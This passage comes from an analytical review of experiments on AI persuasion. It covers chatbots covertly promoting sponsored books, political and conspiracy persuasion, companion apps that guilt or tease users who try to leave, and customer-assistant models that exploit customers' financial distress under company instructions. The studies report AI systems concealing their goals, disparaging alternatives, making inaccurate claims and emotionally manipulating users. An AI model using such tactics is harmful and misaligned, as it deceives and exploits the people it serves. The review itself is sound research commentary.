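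After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and the groups did not differ reliably. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. But about two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book that typically cost more than $7, so most evidently cared little about the book they had picked. Choosing one such book over another doesn't take much conviction.

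The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the dollar again. The share keeping their book fell by about 1 percentage point in the search group and by about 5 points in each group that had faced persuasion, including the one that had seen labels. Only about a third had kept their books the first time, so a 5-point fall means roughly one in seven of them changed their minds. Some people clearly resented the influence once they understood it. But they could only choose between the same book and a dollar. Letting them pick a different book would have shown more directly how many regretted their choice.

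### Why disparaging the alternatives may have worked

Salvi and colleagues then looked for tactics associated with success. They sorted the chatbots' descriptions into eleven strategies, six that promoted a book and five that made it less appealing. For each conversation, they measured the difference between how often the chatbot used each strategy on sponsored books and how often it used it on the others.

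Chatbots instructed to persuade openly praised almost every sponsored book and hardly any others, a difference of 96 percentage points. They gave caveats and warnings 55 points more often for the other books, and perfunctory descriptions 42 points more often. A typical caveat might be that a novel is well written but slow to get going.

The researchers put all eleven strategies into one statistical model to see which best predicted the choice of a sponsored book. Caveats about the other books were the strongest predictor, associated with an increase of about 21 points, followed by perfunctory descriptions of the other books (19 points) and personalised recommendations of sponsored books (12 points). Praise did not predict the choice, but this doesn't show that praise is useless, because there were hardly any conversations without it for comparison.

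These figures don't show that disparaging the alternatives caused the sales, because the chatbot chose its tactics during each conversation. Suppose that 100 customers are open to suggestions and 100 know what they want. The open-minded ones buy a sponsored book 80% of the time and the others 40% of the time, whatever the chatbot says about the alternatives. The chatbot disparages the alternatives in 80 of its conversations with open-minded customers, who leave it room to comment, and in only 20 of the others. Customers would then buy a sponsored book in 72% of the conversations with disparagement and 48% of those without, even though the disparagement had no effect.

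| Customers | Conversations with caveats | Sales | Conversations without caveats | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to suggestions | 80 | 64 | 20 | 16 |
| Know what they want | 20 | 8 | 80 | 32 |
| All | 100 | 72 | 100 | 48 |

In this example, 72% of conversations with caveats end in a sale, compared with 48% of those without. The caveats appear to raise the sales rate by 24 percentage points, although they have no effect.

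The chatbots that hid their aim disparaged other books less and also sold fewer sponsored ones, which suggests that disparagement may help sales. But they also personalised their recommendations only about half as much, which could explain the lower sales instead. To find out, researchers would have to assign the tactics at random, for example by forbidding some of the chatbots to criticise any book.

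### Bias, trust or one-sided information

Sabour et al. and Akbulut et al. both instructed chatbots that already had a secret goal to use psychological tactics as well, and the tactics added little to the chatbots' influence. This is the most direct evidence on the role of bias, because if the chatbots had owed most of their influence to exploiting biases, more tactics aimed at biases should have made a larger difference. The evidence is limited because the chatbots without the extra instructions also used some of the tactics, and a clumsy appeal to guilt may fail where a well-chosen frame would succeed.

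One-sided information is a more likely explanation for much of the effect on book sales. The persuasive chatbots wrote the descriptions of every book they recommended, and the unconcealed ones gave sponsored books an average of 67 more words than the others. Participants had agreed not to look anything up online, so choosing a sponsored book could have been a sensible response to what they had been told. The chatbots rarely invented claims outright, although they often embellished.

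This explanation works less well for the fitness trackers. People could see each tracker's price, reviews and subscription terms before the conversation began, so they had what they needed to find the best one. Some chose badly anyway, probably because they trusted the adviser. In the purchase scenarios, 87% of people found the second chatbot helpful, not far below the 98% for the neutral one. Their trust may have been reasonable, since they had little reason to suspect that the researchers had made the chatbot work against their interests.

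None of the experiments varied only how much people trusted the chatbot. The experiment with the "Sponsored" label came closest. Learning that a seller stands to gain should make customers trust its advice less, yet the label made little difference to sales. As with the warning labels on sycophantic chatbots, this result suggests a bias but doesn't establish one, because the label gave people a reason to doubt the chatbot's descriptions without giving them other information to use instead.

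A better test would show some customers the publisher's description of each book next to the chatbot's. If the chatbot's influence disappeared, it had depended mainly on controlling what customers read about the books. If customers still chose sponsored books, and couldn't say on reflection what was better about them, a bias would be the more likely explanation.

### Small stakes and captive audiences

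A person spending their own savings would probably take more care than one staking a $1 bonus. They would also know more about the products from the brands' reputations, or could find out by asking a friend. Akbulut and colleagues stopped participants from leaving the browser window because a quick search would have revealed that the organisations didn't exist.

Paid participants are also less free to leave than ordinary users. Sabour and colleagues required at least ten turns of conversation and Akbulut and colleagues at least five, whereas a shopper who finds a chatbot pushy can close the page. Some participants may have gone along with the chatbot because they assumed the researchers wanted them to.

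Other features of the experiments could make the measured effects too small. Sabour and colleagues screened out people with mental or physical health conditions, for good ethical reasons, and some of those people might have been easier to manipulate. Salvi and colleagues promoted books at random, while a real advertiser would promote the books a customer was most likely to want. King writes that Google DeepMind is exploring how to run ethical tests in higher-stakes conversations, such as those about deeply held personal beliefs, where people might be more open to influence.

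Each participant also went through the experiment only once. Customers who feel cheated by a chatbot may learn to ignore it, and those who like their purchases may trust it more the next time. StubHub's regular customers kept spending more when the fee appeared late, so experience doesn't necessarily protect people. But ticket buyers see the fee on every visit, while most participants who bought a sponsored book never noticed the steering, so they would have had nothing to learn from.

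## Experiments on why AI arguments persuade

Telling a chatbot with a hidden goal to use psychological tactics added little to its influence, but those experiments couldn't separate the effect of the information it supplied from the effect of people's trust in it. Experiments on political arguments have come closer to separating such effects because researchers varied one factor at a time and tested far more people.

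### Facts against stories and moral appeals

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 LLMs and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with an LLM trying to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

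The researchers randomly gave the LLM one of eight instructions. The basic one was just to be as persuasive as it could. Others were to supply facts and evidence, tell stories, point out that similar people agreed, or borrow techniques from parliamentary debates. In "moral reframing" the LLM appealed to the person's own values, and in "deep canvassing" it drew out the person's views before arguing. The last instruction described all of these strategies and let the model choose.

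The instruction to use facts worked best. It moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction, while the next best strategy beat the basic one by only 1.4 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, techniques that political psychologists developed for changing minds, did worse than the basic instruction. This is evidence against the idea that AI persuades mainly through clever psychology.

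Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Strategies that produced more claims changed opinions more, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. The correlation across the eight strategies was 0.76, with a margin of error from 0.05 to 0.99. Differences in the number of claims accounted for an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the versions they tested. But they randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, and a model that makes more claims probably also writes longer and more confident messages.

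### Size, training and the cost in accuracy

The same experiments compared other ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Effect on persuasion (pp) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power used to train the model | +1.6 |
| A March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of one from August 2024 | +3.5 |
| Picking each reply with a second model that predicts persuasion (open models) | +2.3 |
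| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, not reliable |
| Instructing the model to use facts | +2.3 |
| Giving the model personal information about the participant | +0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size, so the difference came from how OpenAI had trained the model after its initial training on text. For the third row, the researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. The persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the software sent the one with the highest prediction. This increased the opinion change produced by a small version of Llama from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o, but it also lowered accuracy slightly. Hackenburg and colleagues had another LLM check 466,769 claims, and its ratings were close to those of professional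 fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, or 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start, and nearly 30% of their claims were inaccurate.

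The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The false claims more likely appear because a model producing 25 facts in a few minutes runs out of good ones.

### Elections in the United States, Canada and Poland

Opinions about a famous candidate are harder to change than opinions about an obscure policy, so *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested LLMs that argued for real candidates before national elections. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people chatted with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the chats moved support by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and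 that about a third of the effect remained a month later. The effect was largest among people who opposed the candidate the model supported. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes, roughly four times the average effect of the political advertisements that researchers tested in 2016 and 2020.

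In Canada and Poland the effect was about 10 points, perhaps because voters there had less settled views of the candidates than Americans had of Trump. Some of the models there were told not to use facts or evidence. A summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* reports that this cut the effect by more than half in Canada and by about 78% in Poland, and that telling the model not to personalise its arguments made no significant difference.

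This is better evidence for the role of information than a count of claims, because the researchers removed the facts themselves. The evidence is less consistent for voting intentions. In Canada, the share of people who said they would vote for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, rose by 7.2 percentage points when the model could use facts and by 2.5 when it couldn't. But Lin and colleagues found no such difference for his opponent, Mark Carney, or for either Polish candidate. A model that argues for a politician without facts may also sound evasive, which would make it less persuasive apart from the missing information.

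Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so concealment can't explain these results. But they had agreed to a political conversation, and Vargiu and Nai point out that in a real campaign people can ignore the chatbot and hear from the other side.

### Debaters, canvassers and a slower machine

If AI persuades by supplying information quickly, people who are good at arguing should compare better with it when it has to slow down. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this as part of four experiments with 18,978 conversations. Participants typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI. The table shows how much more the AI changed participants' political opinions than each group of human persuaders did.

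| Human persuaders | Number | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. They improved by 1.0 point, which could be due to chance, and still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

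The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7). It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. People also rated its arguments as weaker and reported learning less, and these ratings fell nearly twice as far as those for how enjoyable and understanding it was.

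This supports the informational account, although the restriction changed length and speed together. But the number of claims doesn't explain everything. Judging by the increase that Hackenburg and colleagues report, the coached debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation but did as well as an AI that made 12. They may have chosen better claims, or persuaded people in ways that a count of claims doesn't measure.

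In *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), a UBC Science interview about another experiment, a researcher says that GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader. It used some of the extra space to give practical help, such as recommending vegan brands. It also used longer words, agreed with people more often and was more pleasant to talk to. Any of these differences could have helped it persuade people.

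The AI was also better than humans at persuading people to donate small sums of money. The researchers hired 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years, and let participants give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Participants who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more than those who had chatted about something else, while those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more.

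However, the conversations were typed, which suits an AI, whereas canvassers normally work face to face. The rules also prevented the human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. When the researchers contacted participants again, typically about ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on donations after about four and a half months.

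### Changing minds and getting signatures

Campaigners usually want people to act, not just to agree. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether conversations with LLMs could get British participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty and facial recognition. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate page. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

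The versions of the AI that changed opinions the most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between effects on opinions and on signatures was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second experiment. Neither correlation differed reliably from zero.

These figures compare versions of the AI, not individuals, so they don't rule out that people who changed their minds were more likely to sign. Eight strategies are also very few for estimating a correlation, and all of them raised signing by 16 to 24 points, which left little variation to explain. Opinions moved most among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing rose most among people who did. This is a plausible reason for the mismatch, because someone who already wants to protect trees can sign when asked without first being persuaded.

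Supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective way to get signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of growing commitments raised it by 20.6. Letting the model combine all the strategies raised it most, by 23.7 points.

The ladder of commitments closely resembles the foot-in-the-door technique that Freedman and Fraser tested with lawn signs. A person who signs mainly to stay consistent with what they typed a minute earlier has probably responded to something they wouldn't count as a reason to sign. But this strategy beat plain information by only about 4 points. Most of its effect may have come from the several minutes of attention to a cause and the request to sign, which were common to all the conversations.

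### Arguing for conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo talk with 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory and present evidence against it. Their belief fell by about 20%, which suggested that good evidence can weaken even stubborn beliefs. The study did not show whether an AI could do the same with bad evidence.

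*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An LLM then argued for or against it. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version, which was allowed to lie, did about equally well in both directions. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger than those against it, and said they had learned more from them.

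The researchers then told the ordinary model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points when told to argue against the theory, but raised it by only 4.6 when told to argue for it. Part of the drop came from the 15% of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory, often because it started presenting facts and ended up arguing against it. When it argued for the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect.

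The AI made about 12 substantive claims per conversation in both experiments, so the number of claims alone can't explain its influence. The results seem to conflict with the political experiments, where false claims didn't make the AI more persuasive. But a model can find true facts to support most political positions, whereas few support a false conspiracy theory, so its case for one is weak without invented evidence. It could still palter, using true facts to mislead.

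After a second conversation in which an AI corrected the false claims, belief fell below its starting level, as one would expect if people had been weighing evidence all along and some of it was false. But the correction came immediately and included an admission that the first AI had misled them, which a real deceiver would not offer.

Arguing for the truth also had some advantages. Belief moved by 40 points or more in 16% of people who heard the case against a conspiracy theory, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. In a later experiment, arguments against a theory cut the share of people willing to post in support of it by 24 percentage points. None of the four models tested reliably raised that share by arguing in favour, and any increase was less than 9 points. GPT-5.2, one of the four, mostly argued against the conspiracy theory regardless of its instructions.

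*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for questions with a right answer. When people disagreed with an LLM, it persuaded them 81% of the time when it argued for the true answer and 71% of the time when it argued for a false one. The gap was larger when people were initially confident, presumably because they knew enough to spot a bad argument.

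### Who people think they are talking to

Some of an AI's influence comes from people believing that they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Half believed they were talking to a chatbot and half to another person, although an LLM wrote the replies in both cases. Those who thought it was a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more. They tended to assume that an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it.

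Arguing back helps people test what they have heard, even though trying to persuade a chatbot may well be pointless. The thought that it wouldn't have listened is no reason to accept its opinion. Being swayed for that reason comes closer to exploiting a bias than being swayed by facts does, if the test is whether people would endorse the influence on reflection. This effect can't easily explain why AI beat the debaters, since participants in those experiments didn't know who their partner was, though some may have guessed.

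Trust in AI also matters, although researchers have mostly measured it rather than varied it. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in both directions. Yazan and Verberne (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, found that an AI assistant was more likely than an expert to persuade people, even when it didn't tailor its message to them.

### When personalisation helps

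Personal data added less than half a point to the persuasive effect of LLMs in the largest experiments. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that targeted messages were not clearly better than a generic one. LLMs ought to make personalisation more powerful. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* explains that campaigns used to need a lot of work to profile people and write for each of them, and couldn't hold a conversation with them. One possible reason for the small effect is that a chatbot can already adapt to whatever a person tells it, which leaves less for a profile to add.

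Other studies do find a benefit from personalisation. Akbulut and colleagues cite research in which messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than generic ones. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) gave people charity appeals written for their age, sex, politics and religiosity. Personalisation helped in one of their two experiments. In the other, appeals that didn't match the reader did worse. Participants had only ten cents to give away, so even a real benefit is weak evidence about larger gifts.

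In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI gave participants advice about stocks using information they could also see. Relating that information to a participant's own circumstances changed their decisions, although the recommendation stayed the same. Participants noticed the personalisation and acknowledged its influence. They had learned nothing new about the stocks, so this looks more like a framing effect than the political results do. Changing their decisions would still be reasonable if the personalised advice helped them see why a fact mattered to them.

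### Too many claims to check

In the comparison with human experts, the unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims in a roughly 14-minute conversation, or about one every 23 seconds. Nobody can examine claims at that rate while also reading and typing replies, so it is debatable whether this counts as rational persuasion.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three ways that making more claims could persuade people. Each claim may add a little weight, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. In both cases people respond to reasons. But people may also treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, much as the less involved students in Petty and Cacioppo's experiments relied on surface cues.

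Judging a case by how many facts are offered for it used to be fairly sensible, because a person needed to know a subject well to produce dozens of relevant facts about it. An LLM can produce them for either side with almost no effort, so their number is now a much poorer guide to the strength of the case.

People in these conversations were poor at noticing errors. The share of their partner's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether they thought the partner had made things up, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Even so, they weren't necessarily reasoning badly. If four in five of a source's claims are accurate, someone with no time to check can reasonably believe most of what it says, and whoever allowed the inaccurate claims is at fault.

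A chatbot that makes many claims exploits a limit of attention when its persuasiveness depends on denying people the chance to stop, look something up and come back. An encyclopedia also contains more facts than anyone can verify, but its readers have that chance, so length alone isn't manipulation. The test of the slowed-down AI doesn't show whether chatbots persuade this way, because that AI also made fewer claims. To find out, researchers would need to deliver the same 37 claims at different speeds and give some people the time and means to check them.

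One result counts slightly against the idea that speed overwhelms people's judgement. Opinions formed without much thought tend to fade faster, as Chaiken's early experiments suggested. Yet 14% of the AI's original effect remained at the follow-up, compared with 5% for the human persuaders. Both figures are small and uncertain, but they don't suggest that people had thought less about the AI's arguments.

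## What deployed chatbots and longer field studies show

In most experiments on AI persuasion, paid participants have one conversation on a topic the researchers chose. A few researchers have now studied influence under conditions closer to ordinary use.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports the longest test of covert political persuasion, a preregistered field experiment with 3,160 people randomly assigned to three groups. One group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the person's view of it without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

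Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

If individual scores had a standard deviation of 25 on a 100-point scale, the open conversation would have moved opinion by 9 points, about as much as in the large British experiments. So these participants don't seem to have been unusually hard to persuade. The covert effect would be less than 1 point and may have been zero. With about 1,050 people in each group, a simple comparison has a margin of error of roughly 0.09 standard deviations, although adjusting for people's earlier opinions would narrow it.

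The covert chatbot could only argue with people who raised the subject, so its average effect depended on two things:

average effect = share of people who discuss the policy × effect on those who do

If one user in ten brought up the policy, and the covert arguments moved those users as much as an open conversation would have, the average effect would be 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036, almost exactly the observed figure. The average would be the same if every user discussed the policy but the covert arguments were a tenth as strong as an open conversation. Telling these explanations apart would require a record of how often the subject came up.

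Exposure to political persuasion by chatbots is plausibly low. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to chat with an AI about politics.

Attention probably matters too. Someone who mentions taxes while asking for help with an email wants help with the email, and a chatbot that lectured them about taxes would reveal that it was trying to persuade them. In an open conversation, the person has agreed to think about the policy for several minutes, so the AI can present dozens of facts. People who raise a policy unprompted may also know more about it and be harder to persuade. The open conversation also came after the eight weeks of ordinary use, so its effect had less time to fade.

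*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of 1,500 people, reports as its main finding that disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion. Secrecy should therefore have helped the covert chatbot, but it evidently gained much less by hiding its aim than it lost in attention and argument.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. This argument is convincing for policies that few people discuss with a chatbot, but less so for subjects that people raise themselves.

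### Subjects that users raise themselves

A customer who asks a shop's chatbot which painkiller to buy has already chosen the subject and is paying attention. The eight-week experiment didn't test this situation, but in the shopping experiment, persuasive chatbots sold far more sponsored books.

People also act on what an AI tells them about money. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans and gave some of them up to five minutes with an AI assistant to discuss inflation and their own finances. Most asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally recommended cutting back. The advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their understanding of economic concepts largely unchanged. They had mainly lacked a plan, and the AI openly gave them one, but an adviser with something to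 sell could give them a different one.

Emotional dependence is another outcome that can't be measured with a question about economic policy. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) draws on a trial in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, some about personal topics and others about impersonal ones. It found that emotional support from an AI shifted people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen it. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's research, Gausen (2025) describes longer studies in which people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. New information doesn't easily explain this pattern, and few people would endorse it on reflection.

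Records of real conversations are consistent with these findings but can't establish a cause. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the logs of users, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots in a few months. When either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. The romantic messages may have kept users talking, or users who were already attached may have been more likely both to send such messages and to keep talking.

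### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps offer friendship, romance or support from an AI character. Most earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so they benefit when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when a user tries to leave. Software can often recognise that moment because many people say goodbye. In three sets of real chats, 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations included a farewell, and the share was more than half among some of the longest conversations.

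The researchers first audited six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion before sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." Two people then classified 200 replies from each app.

| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

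The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app, lowers it to 31%. The abstract refers to "real farewells", but an LLM played the users. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, followed by implying that the companion would be hurt. About one manipulative reply in six hinted at something the user would miss by leaving.

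De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the difference between Flourish and the other apps reflects what each company designed its app to do. But users write many of the characters on Character.ai, and a possessive reply may come from a character's role or from fiction in an LLM's training data. The audit can't distinguish these causes from a deliberate decision to keep people talking.

To test whether such replies work, the researchers built their own companion. 1,161 people chatted with it for 15 minutes, sent a farewell and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

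| Reply to the farewell | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Polite goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabbing the user's arm (in words) | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complaining that the user hadn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

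The abstract reports an increase in engagement of up to 14 times. The increase is in the number of messages, and it is so large because people who received a polite goodbye sent hardly any. The most effective reply added less than a minute and a half to the time people spent chatting.

Curiosity helped explain why people stayed to hear "one more thing", and anger helped explain the extra messages after every manipulative reply. Guilt and enjoyment explained neither. But people rated these feelings only after the conversation had ended, so those who stayed may have inferred that they had been curious. Guilt may also take a relationship longer than 15 minutes to develop. In a follow-up experiment, the curiosity tactic worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, but the experiment didn't test guilt.

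The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three-quarters of them, people repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they answered politely. Staying to be polite to software is a good candidate for an exploited bias, since most people would probably not consider a chatbot's feelings a reason to stay. Curiosity is harder to classify, because waiting to hear one more thing is sensible if there is something to hear, but the person has been misled if there isn't.

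In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and imagined that they used the app. They then rated how inclined they would be to stop using it, on a scale up to 100. The average was 70 after the pleading reply, 46 after a neutral goodbye, and 43 after the curiosity tactic. A company that tracked complaints and cancellations might therefore stop making users feel guilty but keep the curiosity tactic, which was the most effective.

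### Audits of models and of sales assistants

Audits of general-purpose chatbots cover more models but are further from everyday use. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts and used other LLMs to check the responses for six kinds of misconduct, including favouring the developer's own products and fostering a false sense of friendship. On average, 48% of the responses contained the misconduct in question. The rate was 13% for sycophancy and 79% for changing the meaning of a text the user had asked the model to rephrase or summarise.

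These figures don't estimate how often chatbots manipulate ordinary users, because Kran and colleagues designed the prompts to provoke misconduct. The models tested are now old, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the newest, and the researchers couldn't test the private instructions that companies add to their chatbots. Later work has extended the list of misconduct. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025), for instance, contains 401 examples in seven categories of harm. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) points out that most such research examines what models produce rather than how users experience it.

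Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, studied the private instructions by writing their own. They gave 15 models the role of customer assistant in up to 540 everyday scenarios. In one, an airline customer with very little money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times when it had no sales goal. When instructed to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the smaller sum.

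The researchers recorded which option each model preferred, then told it to promote the other one. They also paired each customer who disclosed a difficulty with one who said the opposite, such as that money was not an issue. Among nine open models, the share of replies that pushed the company's option rose from 13.9% without the instruction to promote it to 54.1% with it. Disclosing financial strain raised the rate of exploitative replies by 10.4 percentage points more than the matched statement did, and disclosing distress raised it by 6.7. Admitting to knowing little about the subject slightly lowered it.

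Fourteen of the 15 models followed the company's goal. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies, so a capable assistant doesn't have to behave this way. Because no real customers took part, the results measure the models' tendency to push the company's option but don't show how many people would have accepted the voucher.

### Advertising inside chatbots

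A company can sell influence over a chatbot's users by placing an advertisement next to the answer or by letting the advertiser affect the answer itself. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test the first kind in ChatGPT, for American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. It promised to label the advertisements, keep them separate from answers and prevent them from influencing ChatGPT's recommendations. It also promised not to sell users' data to advertisers or show advertisements near sensitive subjects such as health and politics. Anthropic said the following month that its chatbot, Claude, would stay free of advertising. Meta had already begun using people's conversations with its AI to choose the advertisements they see elsewhere on its platforms, and said it would exclude subjects such as religion and health.

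The promise about answers is the most important of these limits, because most of the extra sales in the shopping experiment came from chatbots arguing for the sponsored books.

Users may not notice if a company breaks that promise. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, warn that chatbots can build detailed profiles from everyday conversation and use them for undisclosed, personalised advertising. Many of their participants reported that the AI had influenced their decisions. These self-reports are weaker evidence than purchase records, since people often misjudge what influenced them.

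### Where is all the AI persuasion?

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for the effects that should be visible by now if AI is so persuasive, and found very little. Campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of this, but they lost and did worse than the polls had predicted. OpenAI's first report on foreign influence campaigns that used its models covered five campaigns, none of which had reached a substantial real audience.

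The election result is the weakest part of this argument, because nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. Political advertisements have small effects whether people or AI make them, and using AI mostly just makes them cheaper to produce. The report on influence campaigns dates from 2024 and covers much weaker models than today's.

Tadepalli's evidence on conversations is better. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns that used AI to text voters and respond to their replies, sometimes to persuade them. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied and that 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is about two or three of every thousand voters targeted. Even if each of them moved by 10 points, the average across everyone targeted would move by only about 0.03 points.

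Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. An AI can write almost for free, but a campaign still has to pay to reach voters. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues, from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), that an LLM costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people. Traditional campaigning costs about $100 per persuaded voter.

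One reply is that the most effective influence would be hard to see. Campaigns struggle to buy voters' attention, but a voter who asks a chatbot about a candidate is already giving it. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) reports that campaigns are learning to shape chatbots' answers. It quotes Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a group that supports liberal candidates, as saying that candidates have an "immense amount of control" over those answers. Haines leads a team that built a system for this purpose, so the claim should be treated with some caution. Better information about a candidate could also improve the answers.

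*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* argues that even attempts that seem to fail can create doubt or influence vulnerable people whom researchers never tested. This is possible, since an average can easily hide a strong effect on a small minority, but the lack of a visible effect is not evidence that a hidden one exists.

Commercial influence has had less time to appear, because ChatGPT had no advertisements until 2026. The midterms are also much weaker evidence about shopping than about political persuasion, since election results don't measure whether chatbots change what people buy.

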